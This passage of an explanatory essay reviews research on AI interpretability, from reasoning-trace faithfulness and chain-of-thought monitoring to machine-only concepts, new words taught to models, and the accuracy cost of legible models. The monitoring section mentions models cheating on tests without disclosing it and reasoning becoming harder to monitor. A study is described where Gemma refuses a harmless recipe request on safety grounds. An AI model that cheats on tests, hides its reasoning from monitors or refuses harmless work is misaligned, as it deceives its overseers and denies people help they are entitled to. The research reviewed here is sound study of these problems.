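The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the researchers removed the rest of the trace when they altered the early part, which left the model no later working that might have corrected the errors. But the early numbers clearly influenced the answer. Before the jump, models often settled on a different answer for a while and then dropped it, which suggests that they were still working the problem out. After the jump, they often wrote that they were checking or doubting the result, but this text had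 little effect. A reader therefore has more reason to trust the early working than the checks at the end.

These results also weaken the argument about the "aha moment". Scalena and colleagues could usually tell from a model's activations whether it had settled on its final answer, so an "aha" could mark an internal change, though the word may not appear when that change happens.

A trace isn't necessarily informative just because a model needs it. The maze models needed traces, yet the swapped traces were irrelevant to the maze. The experiment with altered numbers is better evidence because it tested how changing the trace's content affected the answer. It shows that the numbers mattered, but not that the surrounding sentences correctly describe how the model used them.

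Some evidence suggests that traces are more informative on harder problems. According to Scalena and colleagues, Boppana and colleagues (2026) found that models working on difficult tasks were less likely to keep writing out reasoning for an answer they had already reached. But in Scalena and colleagues' own results, the choice of model made more difference than the difficulty of the task. Deciding on a loan from income, debts and missed payments is easy for a modern language model, which could do it without a trace. Evidence about harder problems therefore gives our applicant little reason to believe what the trace says.

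Traces are more useful for monitoring than for explaining, because a monitor does not need every trace to be faithful. If a model writes that it plans to cheat on a test, somebody should investigate, even though other models might cheat without writing that they plan to. Kambhampati and colleagues still advise against relying on traces where safety is critical, and prefer checking the answer itself. Checking works well for a maze, but a lender cannot check whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan.

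### Reasoning without visible text

The argument from necessity also becomes weaker as models improve. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

Models' ability to solve problems without a trace rises with improvements in pretraining, the stage at which they learn to predict text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with lower perplexity, meaning more accurate text prediction, reason better without a trace. Some changes to a model's design also improve reasoning without a trace. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence of the link with perplexity and asks developers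 to publish their own figures. Better prediction is a basic aim of pretraining, so developers are unlikely to give it up to keep traces informative.

OpenAI cautions that a model's ability to reason without written steps is an imperfect measure of how hard it is to monitor. A model with this ability may still write down its reasoning truthfully, and will still need to write it down for harder problems. But readers will have less and less reason to be sure that the reasoning had to appear in the text.

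### Do people do any better?

People's explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable too. The standard reference is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. Kambhampati and colleagues cite it for the point that explanations people give afterwards are meant to teach or convince the listener, and may reveal little about the process that produced the behaviour. For example, a loan officer may sincerely give a missed payment as the reason for a decision that was actually based on the manager's opinion.

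Loan officers cannot fully explain their own thinking, which is a reason not to demand a complete account of a model's computation. This comparison fits the summaries that models write after answering better than it fits traces, which come before the answer and can affect it, as altering the numbers showed.

It does not excuse leaving out the manager's note. If an officer had refused our applicant because of the manager's opinion but blamed the missed payment, she would have good grounds for complaint, however common such mistakes are. A model could also repeat the omission in thousands of decisions. The lender has less excuse for failing to notice the omission in a model's explanation, because it can delete the note and run the model again, whereas an officer who has read the note cannot forget it at will.

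## What if a machine uses concepts for which people have no words?

An explanation could leave out the manager's note, the gambling or the seasonal income, but all three have ordinary names. Unit B in the lender's toy network is harder to explain because no ordinary word describes the combination it responds to. If a decision depends on a concept like this, people may not be able to state the reason briefly in familiar words.

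*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that AI systems have many concepts for which people have no words, and that people will need new words (neologisms) to talk about them. This goes further than the lingua franca proposal, in which the interface mostly uses symbols that people already understand.

### Two overlapping sets

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim picture two overlapping circles, H for the concepts people have and M for the concepts a machine has. Chess players and chess programs both have something like "king safety", so it belongs in the overlap. MYCIN had no concept of death, which would put death in H alone. They suggest that M alone contains whatever lay behind AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, a top Go player. The move astonished experts, and the three researchers think the program may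 have recognised a general pattern that people had never noticed and still do not understand.

The overlap can arise without human teaching. AlphaZero, a later program from the same company, learned chess only by playing against itself. According to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), researchers could still detect many human chess concepts in its activations.

Even where human and machine concepts overlap, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect the two versions to differ. OpenAI found a unit in a language network that roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and researchers called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would label its concept sentiment<sub>M</sub>, as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.

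They also see an advantage in being able to combine new words with familiar ones, and in the practical level of detail that a useful word has. Nobody needs a word for the exact position of the chairs around a table, while "thing" is too general to convey much. A complete map of a network's workings would also be too detailed. Biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of a tiny worm, but that has not been enough to understand it.

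The paper does not try to prove its assumption that people and machines have different concepts, but it considers two replies that would make new words unnecessary.

### Will larger models come to share our concepts?

H and M presumably overlap more now that language models can write poems and code than they did when models could barely write a coherent paragraph. The difference might disappear if that trend continues, but Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that some differences look permanent, such as the way one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's response. They add that the gap will probably widen once machines outperform people, because machines will then, by definition, do things that people do not know how to do.

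This rebuttal is too hasty. The odd reactions to prompts occur in current systems and may not persist in later ones. A pocket calculator outperforms everyone at long multiplication using only concepts people already have. A game-playing program might likewise win by using ordinary concepts to calculate further ahead, so neither superhuman play nor one astonishing move proves that it has new concepts.

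Measurements are a better guide, but many compare models only with each other. These test the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks' representations grow more alike as the networks become more capable, even if one learned from text and another from images. After calibrating the usual measures, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds little evidence that the overall structure converges, but growing similarity in which items are close neighbours. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) finds that language models' representations are very similar in broad layout and less so in which items are neighbours. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that newer language models continue to converge with image models if the captions are clean and informative. These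 results don't settle whether machines' concepts match ours, because two networks' representations could grow more alike while both became less like human ones.

In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (Hong, Shao and Feng, 2026), twenty people and five language models rated 766 Mandarin words from spoken stories on ten aspects of meaning, such as movement, time and emotion. The researchers also recorded the brain activity of a storyteller and 22 listeners, and tested whether the ratings helped explain how closely the listeners' activity followed the storyteller's. The larger models came closer to people both in their ratings and in how well those ratings explained the brain activity, but gaps remained, the biggest being for emotion, social content and whether something is alive. The newest of the five models was GPT-4.1, so current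 models may have narrowed these gaps.

Other comparisons with people support this, though the size of the effect is uncertain. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) finds that larger models are closer to human judgements of similarity even before any special training. But *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a study in which larger models matched brain activity better, but this advantage shrank or even reversed once the researchers controlled for the number of dimensions.

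Human and machine concepts therefore seem to converge, but only partly. A lender can reasonably expect a modern model to have a concept that matches "missed payment", but has more reason to doubt the match for words such as "responsible", which express a social judgement.

### Would a longer description do?

People often extend their knowledge by combining existing words rather than coining new ones, so perhaps we only need methods that translate a machine's concepts into ordinary sentences. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that every concept may have such a description, but object that it could be long and cumbersome. Without the word "house", we would have to describe a house every time we mentioned one, and we could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

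They concede more here than their title suggests. If a long description is possible, our existing vocabulary is sufficient but inconvenient, and we can use the description to define the new word. The inconvenience matters because people can keep only a few things in mind at once.

Unit B, however, is hard to understand even though a one-line formula describes it completely. Anyone can apply the formula without seeing why income, debts and missed payments belong together in this way. If the lender's engineers called the unit's value "blick", they could mention it more easily but would understand it no better. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that naming a concept is not the same as understanding it. They recommend looking for concepts just beyond what people already know, which a learner could grasp with some help.

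### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for such concepts in chess. AlphaZero chooses its moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations. The search yields one line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rejects. The researchers assume that a concept accounts for the preference, and that it corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. They look for a direction v such that

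v · z<sup>+</sup> ≥ v · z<sup>−</sup>

at every step, where z<sup>+</sup> and z<sup>−</sup> are the activations on the preferred and rejected lines. The dot means that we multiply matching numbers and add the products. Suppose that a layer had only three activations, which were (3, 1, 4) on the preferred line and (1, 2, 4) on the rejected one. The direction (1, 0, 0) would fit, because it gives 3 against 1. The method favours directions like this, with many zeros, in order to leave out irrelevant information. The two layers that the researchers searched have 16,384 activations each.

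Many of the resulting directions represent familiar concepts or apply to only one position, so the researchers selected from them in several ways:

- **Late learning.** They used only positions in which AlphaZero and a somewhat weaker version of it disagreed about the best move. This makes elementary concepts less likely.
- **Teachability.** They found more positions that fitted each direction and used some of them to train an early version of AlphaZero, which had rarely chosen the right move in such positions. They then tested it on the rest. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
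- **Novelty.** They tried to reconstruct each direction from patterns of activation in AlphaZero's own games, and then from patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder.

At these rates, about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive. The novelty test shows that a concept is unusual in recorded human games, but a grandmaster might understand an idea well and seldom get the chance to play it. The general evidence that AlphaZero has learned something new to people is also modest. In one layer, the activations for its games varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for grandmasters' games.

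One example shows how hard these concepts are to put into words. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, where a black pawn could chase it away, and then to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defence of Black's king. In one continuation, White could then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Chess players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but not about combining them in this way. Schut and colleagues gave a rough description of the concept, warned that it might be incomplete, and said it was unclear exactly what their examples had in common.

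### Teaching four grandmasters

The researchers therefore taught the concepts without words. They worked with four grandmasters, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have won a world title of some kind. Each grandmaster tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts, without being told which puzzles shared a concept.

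| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

These figures come from the journal article. An earlier and longer account, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), gave the last score as 44 per cent, which would be 7 of 16.

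All four grandmasters improved, but they solved only 11 more puzzles in total, and the fourth solved only one more. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues put the standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in that average, at 0.12. However, eight rises, three ties and two falls imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the result is less certain than they suggest. They themselves call the study a proof of concept.

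The researchers compared AI pupils trained on a concept with AI pupils trained on random positions, but the study had no control group for people. No grandmaster tried the second set of puzzles without the lessons, or after studying AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions. The grandmasters may therefore have simply learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who routinely search for unobvious ideas. Their argument is plausible, but they did not test it.

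The scoring is another problem, because an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. This could understate what the grandmasters learned, because in the final round they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but played something else. It could also overstate their understanding. One grandmaster got a puzzle right in the first round but missed some of the finer ideas behind the move. A higher score therefore shows that a grandmaster got better at predicting AlphaZero's moves, but it is only indirect evidence that the grandmaster learned the concept behind them.

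Go provides evidence from many more players, though not from an experiment. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on each other in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This interdependence peaked in the years after AlphaGo's victory and has remained high, close to the level in games between strong programs. But it had been rising since about 2008, when Go programs were much weaker, so AlphaGo cannot explain the whole change.

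If players have absorbed machine concepts in this way, they may be unable to put much of what they have learned into words. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that AI models can now explain their actions in English, which could make learning from them easier. But those explanations may be no more faithful than others that language models write.

### Do human concepts fade in the deeper layers?

Some researchers think that a network moves away from human concepts while making a single decision. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. Experts had labelled chess positions with strategic concepts, such as control of the centre. The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect six of these concepts in the network's activations.

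The classifiers were up to 85 per cent accurate in the early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent by layer 15 of 18. Since each answer was yes or no, guessing would score 50 per cent. Accuracy also fell in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces and so makes memorised openings useless. With the best type of classifier, it fell by 4 to 11 percentage points.

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien representations", but their results do not show this. A low score means that a simple classifier could not find one of six human concepts in a layer, not that the layer contains a concept people lack. The human concept might still be there in a more complicated form, or the network might have already used it and dropped it, since the last layers only have to produce a move.

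AlphaZero does not show the same decline. Schut and colleagues tested its late layers with concepts from the same collection of labelled positions, and the directions they found gave the right result in 90 to 92 per cent of cases. The two tests differ, but the contrast suggests that the decline depends on the network or the method.

### Teaching a model a new word

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also proposed a way to add a word to a language model's vocabulary, which Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested more thoroughly. A language model stores an embedding for each token, a list of numbers that represents the token when it appears in the input. The method trains one new embedding:

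1. Add a new token and give it the embedding of an unrelated word, such as "accurate".
2. Put the token into requests of the form "Give me a ___ answer". Pair each request with one response that has the desired quality and one that does not.
3. Adjust the new embedding until the desired responses become more likely, and leave the rest of the model frozen.

Because nothing else changes, the model behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.

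Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues taught Google's small model Gemma 3 seven new words, each with 2,100 training examples. They then measured how far each word moved the model's behaviour from its ordinary answers towards the training examples. Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples for the word for single-sentence answers averaged 1.2, so an average of about 22 would mean that the word had closed half the gap.

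They also asked the model what each new word meant. To check its answers, they replaced the new word in the request with the description or synonym and measured the effect, a method they call plug-in evaluation. The table shows the percentage of the gap closed. Figures above 100 mean the answers went further than the training examples.

| Intended behaviour | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
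|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36 | 39 | 24 |
| Short answers | 105 | 110 | 58 |
| Single sentences | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Refusal | 95 | 76 | 44 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 24 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 39 |

The new words worked well for everything except long answers. The descriptions did nearly as well on average, which seems to support the view that ordinary language is enough, although Gemma had help writing them. It answered 12 questions about each word, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the answers into one instruction.

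A description can also produce the right behaviour without giving the right meaning. The training examples for "wrong answers" were factually wrong or badly flawed, whereas the description called for replies such as a random word or a string of characters. The description scored 127 per cent because gibberish is a wrong answer, but nobody could learn from the description what the examples had in common. Plug-in evaluation therefore tests whether a description controls the model, not whether it is an accurate definition.

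All seven behaviours are human concepts with ordinary names, so we learn little from them about concepts that only machines have. In a further experiment that came closer, the researchers trained a word for answers that Gemini rates as more probable than a reference answer, a quality for which English has no word. With the new word, Gemma produced such answers 67 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent when given only a few examples. The researchers could then ask for this quality, but they still could not say what it consisted of.

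Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim had earlier tried to learn about a model's own standards. They had Gemma score its answers out of 5 and trained a new word to describe the high-scoring ones. When they used this word to request extremely good answers, the answers scored 3.8 on average, compared with 3.2 when they requested the opposite. Gemma refused on safety grounds when they requested the opposite of a good tiramisu recipe. People could infer from this that the model gives refusals low marks, although the difference in average scores was small.

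Later work uses similar methods. *Concept Tokens* (2026) trains a new embedding from written definitions alone, so a description can sometimes be enough to teach a model a word. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) trains a token to stand for an unwanted trait, includes it in the prompt during further training, and removes the token before people use the model. This method doesn't require anyone to understand the token.

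### When "lack" means "short"

In the table, the high-scoring synonym for the single-sentence word was "statement", which makes some sense. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues found a stranger synonym, "lack", in an informal test. They asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the word they had trained to produce single sentences. Gemma falsely replied that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and included "lack" in its list.

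The researchers then asked the original questions again, adding "Give me a lack answer". Gemma's average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its method for making tiramisu, for example, consisted of three ingredients and the word "Repeat". Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer also shrank, from 37 sentences to 4, although that model had never been given the new word.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that people see as unrelated to another but that has the same effect on models. Weaker examples include "unrivaled", which made answers more flattering, and "tiny", which made them more often wrong. The researchers did not ask other people what a "lack answer" might be, and some might guess that something would be missing from it. Both models come from Google, so other companies' models may respond differently. Still, few people would choose "lack" to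 ask for a short answer or expect it to produce one.

This matters for any vocabulary that people assume they share with a machine. The lingua franca argument is mainly about symbols that a system invents for itself, which at least look unfamiliar. "Lack" is an ordinary English word, so a reader has no reason to suspect that a model treats it differently. Checking with another model would not reveal the difference, since Gemini and Gemma agreed about "lack". The model's own definition would not reveal it either, as the invented Greek shows.

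Even a good record of agreement with people can be misleading. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), the correlation between GPT-4's judgements of sentences and people's was typically between 0.60 and 0.90, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The match was much weaker when the researchers compared how the sentences related to each other. So a model may use a word as people do in the cases somebody has checked, but use it differently in others.

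A lender can test whether a language model applies the most important words as the lender intends. Suppose the lender tells the model to refuse applicants with "unsteady work". It could replace the phrase with its own definition, such as three employers in two years, and see whether the model still refuses the same people. It could also ask loan officers and applicants to sort some cases, since people may disagree about the phrase too.

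If the machine's version of a concept differs from people's, the lender can avoid the word, define it, or give the machine's version a new name. A new name might suit engineers who work with the model every day and have time to learn what it means. Our applicant will read only one letter, so a statement that her "blick" was only 0.70 would not help her.

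## How much performance does legible reasoning cost?

A lender could avoid terms such as "blick" by choosing a model whose reasoning people can follow, like its list of three rules. But if that model were less accurate, the lender would turn away more people who would have repaid and lend to more who would not. People who say that legible reasoning costs accuracy may mean any of three things:

- The most accurate model for a task is one that people cannot follow. We can test this by comparing the best legible model with the best model of any kind.
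- Making a particular model legible lowers its accuracy. We can test this by comparing the model with a legible version of itself.
- Training a model only to be accurate makes its reasoning harder to follow. We can test this by comparing its reasoning before and after such training.

Discussions often merge these claims into a single curve that shows accuracy falling as legibility rises. DARPA, the US military's research agency, published such a graph in 2016 when it announced a programme on explainable AI. Rudin points out that the graph was not based on data and that its axes had no units.

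### Three rules against 130 factors

Rudin argues that complicated models often have no significant advantage on tables of data whose columns already mean something, such as income or number of arrests. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in decisions about bail and parole. It takes more than 130 factors into account. A program called CORELS used data from Broward County, Florida, to produce a much shorter way of predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years:

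1. Predict an arrest if the person is male and aged 18 to 20.
2. Predict an arrest if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
3. Predict an arrest if the person has more than three prior offences.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS searches for the list with the lowest value of

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must lower the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. On the Florida data, the program found the best possible list in under a minute. The list had three rules, and its rates of correct predictions and false alarms were similar to those of COMPAS.

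Clerks are also more likely to make a mistake on a long questionnaire. If they mistype 1 per cent of the answers, nearly three-quarters of the forms would contain an error, because the chance that all 130 answers are right is 0.99<sup>130</sup>, or 27 per cent.

COMPAS was a weak baseline, however, because experts designed it by hand, without machine learning. Rudin thinks people could interpret it if its owner published it. The comparison shows that COMPAS's secrecy and 130 factors did not make it more accurate than three rules, but the best machine-learned model might still be more accurate than those rules.

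Her lending example is more relevant to our applicant. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an additive model instead, and she reports that interpretable models did as well as black boxes on this data. An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results. For example, a first missed payment might raise the risk score a lot and a fifth hardly at all. A loan officer can look at the curve for missed payments without considering the other curves.

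### Why many models can be equally accurate

Whether someone repays a loan depends partly on luck. Suppose 100 applicants have identical records, and 30 of them later default because of illnesses or job losses that nobody could have foreseen. No model can do better than predicting that all 100 will repay, which is right 70 times. A single rule can make that prediction as accurately as a network with a billion parameters.

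Luck also makes it hard to tell which model is better. If a model is right about 70 per cent of loans, a test on 1,000 loans will typically miss that figure by about 1.4 percentage points. Many quite different models may fall within such a margin. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set contains every model f for which

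error(f) ≤ lowest error + chosen margin.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which the Rashomon set must contain a simple model. We can picture each model as a point, with similar models close together. Suppose that every complicated model has a simple one within a distance δ. If the Rashomon set contains the whole ball of radius δ around some complicated model, it also contains the simple model in that ball, which must therefore be accurate enough to belong to the set. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that the more such balls fit into the set without overlapping, the more simple models it must contain.

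Listing every accurate model is usually impossible, but *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests a quick check. The lender can train several very different kinds of model on its records. If they all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large, and a simple model may do just as well.

The argument fails if no simple model performs nearly as well as the good complicated ones. It is also weaker when outcomes depend little on chance, as when a model identifies a chair in a photograph. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, accepts that very complex networks dominate work on images and language. She writes that on many noisy problems such networks "haven't made a dent" because they can't. Recent results on tabular data test that claim.

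### Comparisons on tables of data

The two main alternatives to additive models for tabular data are boosted trees and tabular foundation models. Boosted trees combine hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before it. A tabular foundation model is a large neural network already trained on many tables, often artificial ones. It takes the lender's old records and a new application as input and predicts the outcome without further training.

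In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) compared how well ten models identified people who had had a heart attack, using a health survey of 442,067 people. The score in the table is the chance that a model ranks a random person who had had a heart attack above a random person who had not, so guessing would score 0.5.

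| Model | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Weighted sum | 0.8405 |
| Explainable boosting machine | Additive | 0.8430 |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 0.8430 |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 0.8439 |
| TabICL | Foundation model | 0.8440 |

The additive model scored within 0.001 of the best model. The choice of data had a much larger effect. Earlier studies had included whether a person had a diagnosis of heart disease or a chest scan, either of which may come after a heart attack and so reveal that the person had one. Removing these two items lowered every model's score by about 0.05, roughly fifty times the gap between the additive model and the best one. The additive model took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while TabICL took 19 minutes.

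This is the kind of problem on which Rudin's argument should work, since even a weighted sum did nearly as well as anything else. Collections of many datasets are less favourable to it. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, ranked six models by how well they predicted numbers in small tables. The average ranks, where 1 is best, included:

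- 1.63 for the foundation model TabPFN
- 2.26 for an explainable boosting machine
- 3.30 for XGBoost
- 4.33 for linear regression
- 4.78 for a decision tree

The additive model outperformed the boosted trees but not the foundation model. To improve it, the researchers had used the foundation model to find four combinations of inputs worth adding. Additive models need such additions when the effect of one input depends on another. For example, if debts were dangerous only for people with unsteady work, separate curves for debts and work could not represent this. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy on data dominated by complicated combinations of inputs.

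The single tree came last, though Rudin would probably object to how such trees are usually built. Common programs choose one split at a time, while newer ones search for the best small tree as a whole.

Ranks do not show how large the differences are. *TabTune* (2025) reports that foundation models are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN averaged 0.854 on 49 datasets and XGBoost averaged 0.828. Given the margin of error, the difference is between 0.010 and 0.047.

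Foundation models have also improved quickly. A ranking in *TabArena* (2025), which introduced a public benchmark of 51 datasets, placed boosted trees and conventional neural networks above the foundation models TabPFN and TabICL. By November 2026, newer foundation models were at the top. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) lists LimiX-2 and Kumo-Tabular among the leaders, and *TabAbax* (2026) reports that Kumo-Tabular won 94.6 per cent of its comparisons with other methods.

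On average, the most accurate models for tables are now neural networks that people cannot follow, and Rudin's "because they can't" was too strong. But the lender has only one table, and the accuracy gap on it could be negligible, as in the heart study, or several percentage points. A gap of two points would mean 200 more wrong decisions in every 10,000 applications.

Legible models can also recover some accuracy by exposing faults in the data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on any fixed set of data. Interpreting the results helped her team correct the data, which significantly improved the predictions.

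### What kind of legibility?

The three-rule list and the explainable boosting machine are legible in different ways. Anyone can work through the rules in their head. The heart model had 37 inputs, each with its own curve, plus terms for pairs of inputs. A reader could inspect any one of these curves or terms but could hardly take in the whole model at once. Lipton would call it decomposable but not simulatable.

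*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared 16 legible methods with one another on 216 datasets, but did not compare them with black boxes. Explainable boosting machines and programs that search for short formulas did best at predicting numbers. For yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone will default, no method was consistently best, and the properties of a dataset did not predict which would do best, so a lender would have to try several. Methods that look for especially compact models also took much longer to train, but the extra training time would not make the lender's decisions worse.

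Researchers can also make part of a foundation model legible. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) replaces the model's final step so that every prediction is a weighted average of past outcomes. If three past borrowers received weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for our applicant, and only the first two defaulted, her risk score would be 0.5 + 0.3, or 0.8.

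On 55 datasets, this method did about as well as existing foundation models because it left most of the model unchanged. The applicant could see exactly which borrowers had counted against her, but she could not follow how a neural network had calculated their similarity to her.

### Turning a learned policy into rules

Many AI systems learn a policy, or method for choosing actions, by trial and error. In *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how much performance a mobile phone network loses when readable formulas or rules replace such a policy. One policy they studied divided radio capacity among three types of traffic, and the other decided when a phone should switch from one cell (the area that one antenna serves) to another.

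Experts first named four or five concepts for each task, such as "slice load" or "target signal quality". Small neural networks learned to compute these concepts from the raw measurements. A search program then looked for formulas or rules over the concepts that would imitate the original policy. For switching cells, it produced rules like these, with every quantity on a scale from 0 to 1:

1. Switch if the other cell's signal is better by more than 0.12 and its load is below 0.47.
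2. Switch if the current signal is below 0.32 and the other is above 0.58.
3. Switch if service has degraded by more than 0.50, the other signal is above 0.63 and the other cell's load is below 0.42.
4. Otherwise, stay.

An engineer could check these line by line. The table shows how much of the original policy's reward (its score for good service) remained after various replacements.

| Replacement | Dividing capacity | Switching cells |
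|---|---|---|
| Concepts and a small neural network | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| Concepts and formulas or rules | 78.2% | 87.1% |
| Concepts and a weighted sum | 74.3% | 79.4% |
| Formulas or rules over raw measurements | 58.3% | 54.3% |

In both tasks, about 13 percentage points of performance were lost whether the concepts fed into rules or a neural network. For switching cells, the rules did as well as the network, so making the last step readable caused no further loss. For dividing capacity, the formulas lost another 8.6 points. Given Sun's trade-off, we would expect some of the initial loss, because no reasoning can restore what the concepts leave out. But imitation itself may also have caused part of it. The researchers did not rule this out by testing a small network that imitated the policy from raw measurements.

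The concepts greatly helped the search for rules. Without them, the program had to look for patterns among a dozen or more measurements, and the reward fell by almost half.

The figure of 78.2 per cent partly reflects two checks on the formulas' actions. Before acting, the system corrects any action that breaks a fixed limit. If another small neural network predicts trouble, the system instead reuses an action that worked in similar conditions. Without these checks, the formulas kept only 62.2 per cent of the reward. With them, the system missed its data speed targets 3.6 per cent of the time, compared with 7.4 per cent for the original policy, which had no such checks. An operator might prefer this version despite its lower reward. The test used 14 phones in one building, so the losses could be different on a public network.

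Concept bottlenecks gave similarly mixed results on images, with no loss of accuracy on knee x-rays and a modest loss on birds.

### Which traces help a language model learn?

*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) examines whether the written reasoning traces that help a language model most are also the ones people find easiest to follow. It uses questions about overlapping dates. For example, the model gets a list of facts showing that a man worked for a university from 1965 to 1966 and for a museum from 1964 to 1975, and has to work out who else employed him while he was at the university.

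The researchers trained four small models, with between one and eight billion parameters, on correct answers paired with one of four kinds of text:

- traces written by DeepSeek's R1
- summaries of those traces
- explanations of the answer based on those traces
- short correct traces from a program, which named the type of overlap and quoted the relevant fact

R1's traces gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models, and the smallest model gained the most from them. The program's correct traces gave the worst results of the four kinds. The researchers then recruited 100 people in four groups of 25. Each group saw five examples of only one kind of text and rated it from 1 to 5.

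| Rating | R1's traces | Summaries | Explanations | Correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped me understand the conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

The traces that were most useful for training the models were therefore the hardest for people to read, and the most readable traces helped least. But this does not show that legibility made the correct traces poor training material. They averaged about 45 words and followed a fixed pattern, while R1's were long, included comparisons of alternatives and came from a much larger model. Any of these differences might explain the result.

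*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), a fuller account of the research, also reports results for incorrect traces with the same short pattern. One small model answered 60.3 per cent of the questions correctly after training without traces, 52.9 per cent with correct traces and 63.9 per cent with incorrect ones. The incorrect traces were neither longer nor more complicated than the correct ones, so legibility alone cannot account for the difference. But on another set of questions, taken from web searches, correct traces raised the same model's accuracy from 3.4 to 26.3 per cent.

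The ratings also record only what people thought of the text. Nobody tested whether readers could use it to predict the model's answers.

Bhambri and colleagues recommend producing explanations for people separately from the traces that models learn from. The high ratings for summaries suggest that this could work with little loss of accuracy. But faithfulness would suffer, since the summaries would play no part in producing the answer.

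### Training for correct answers alone

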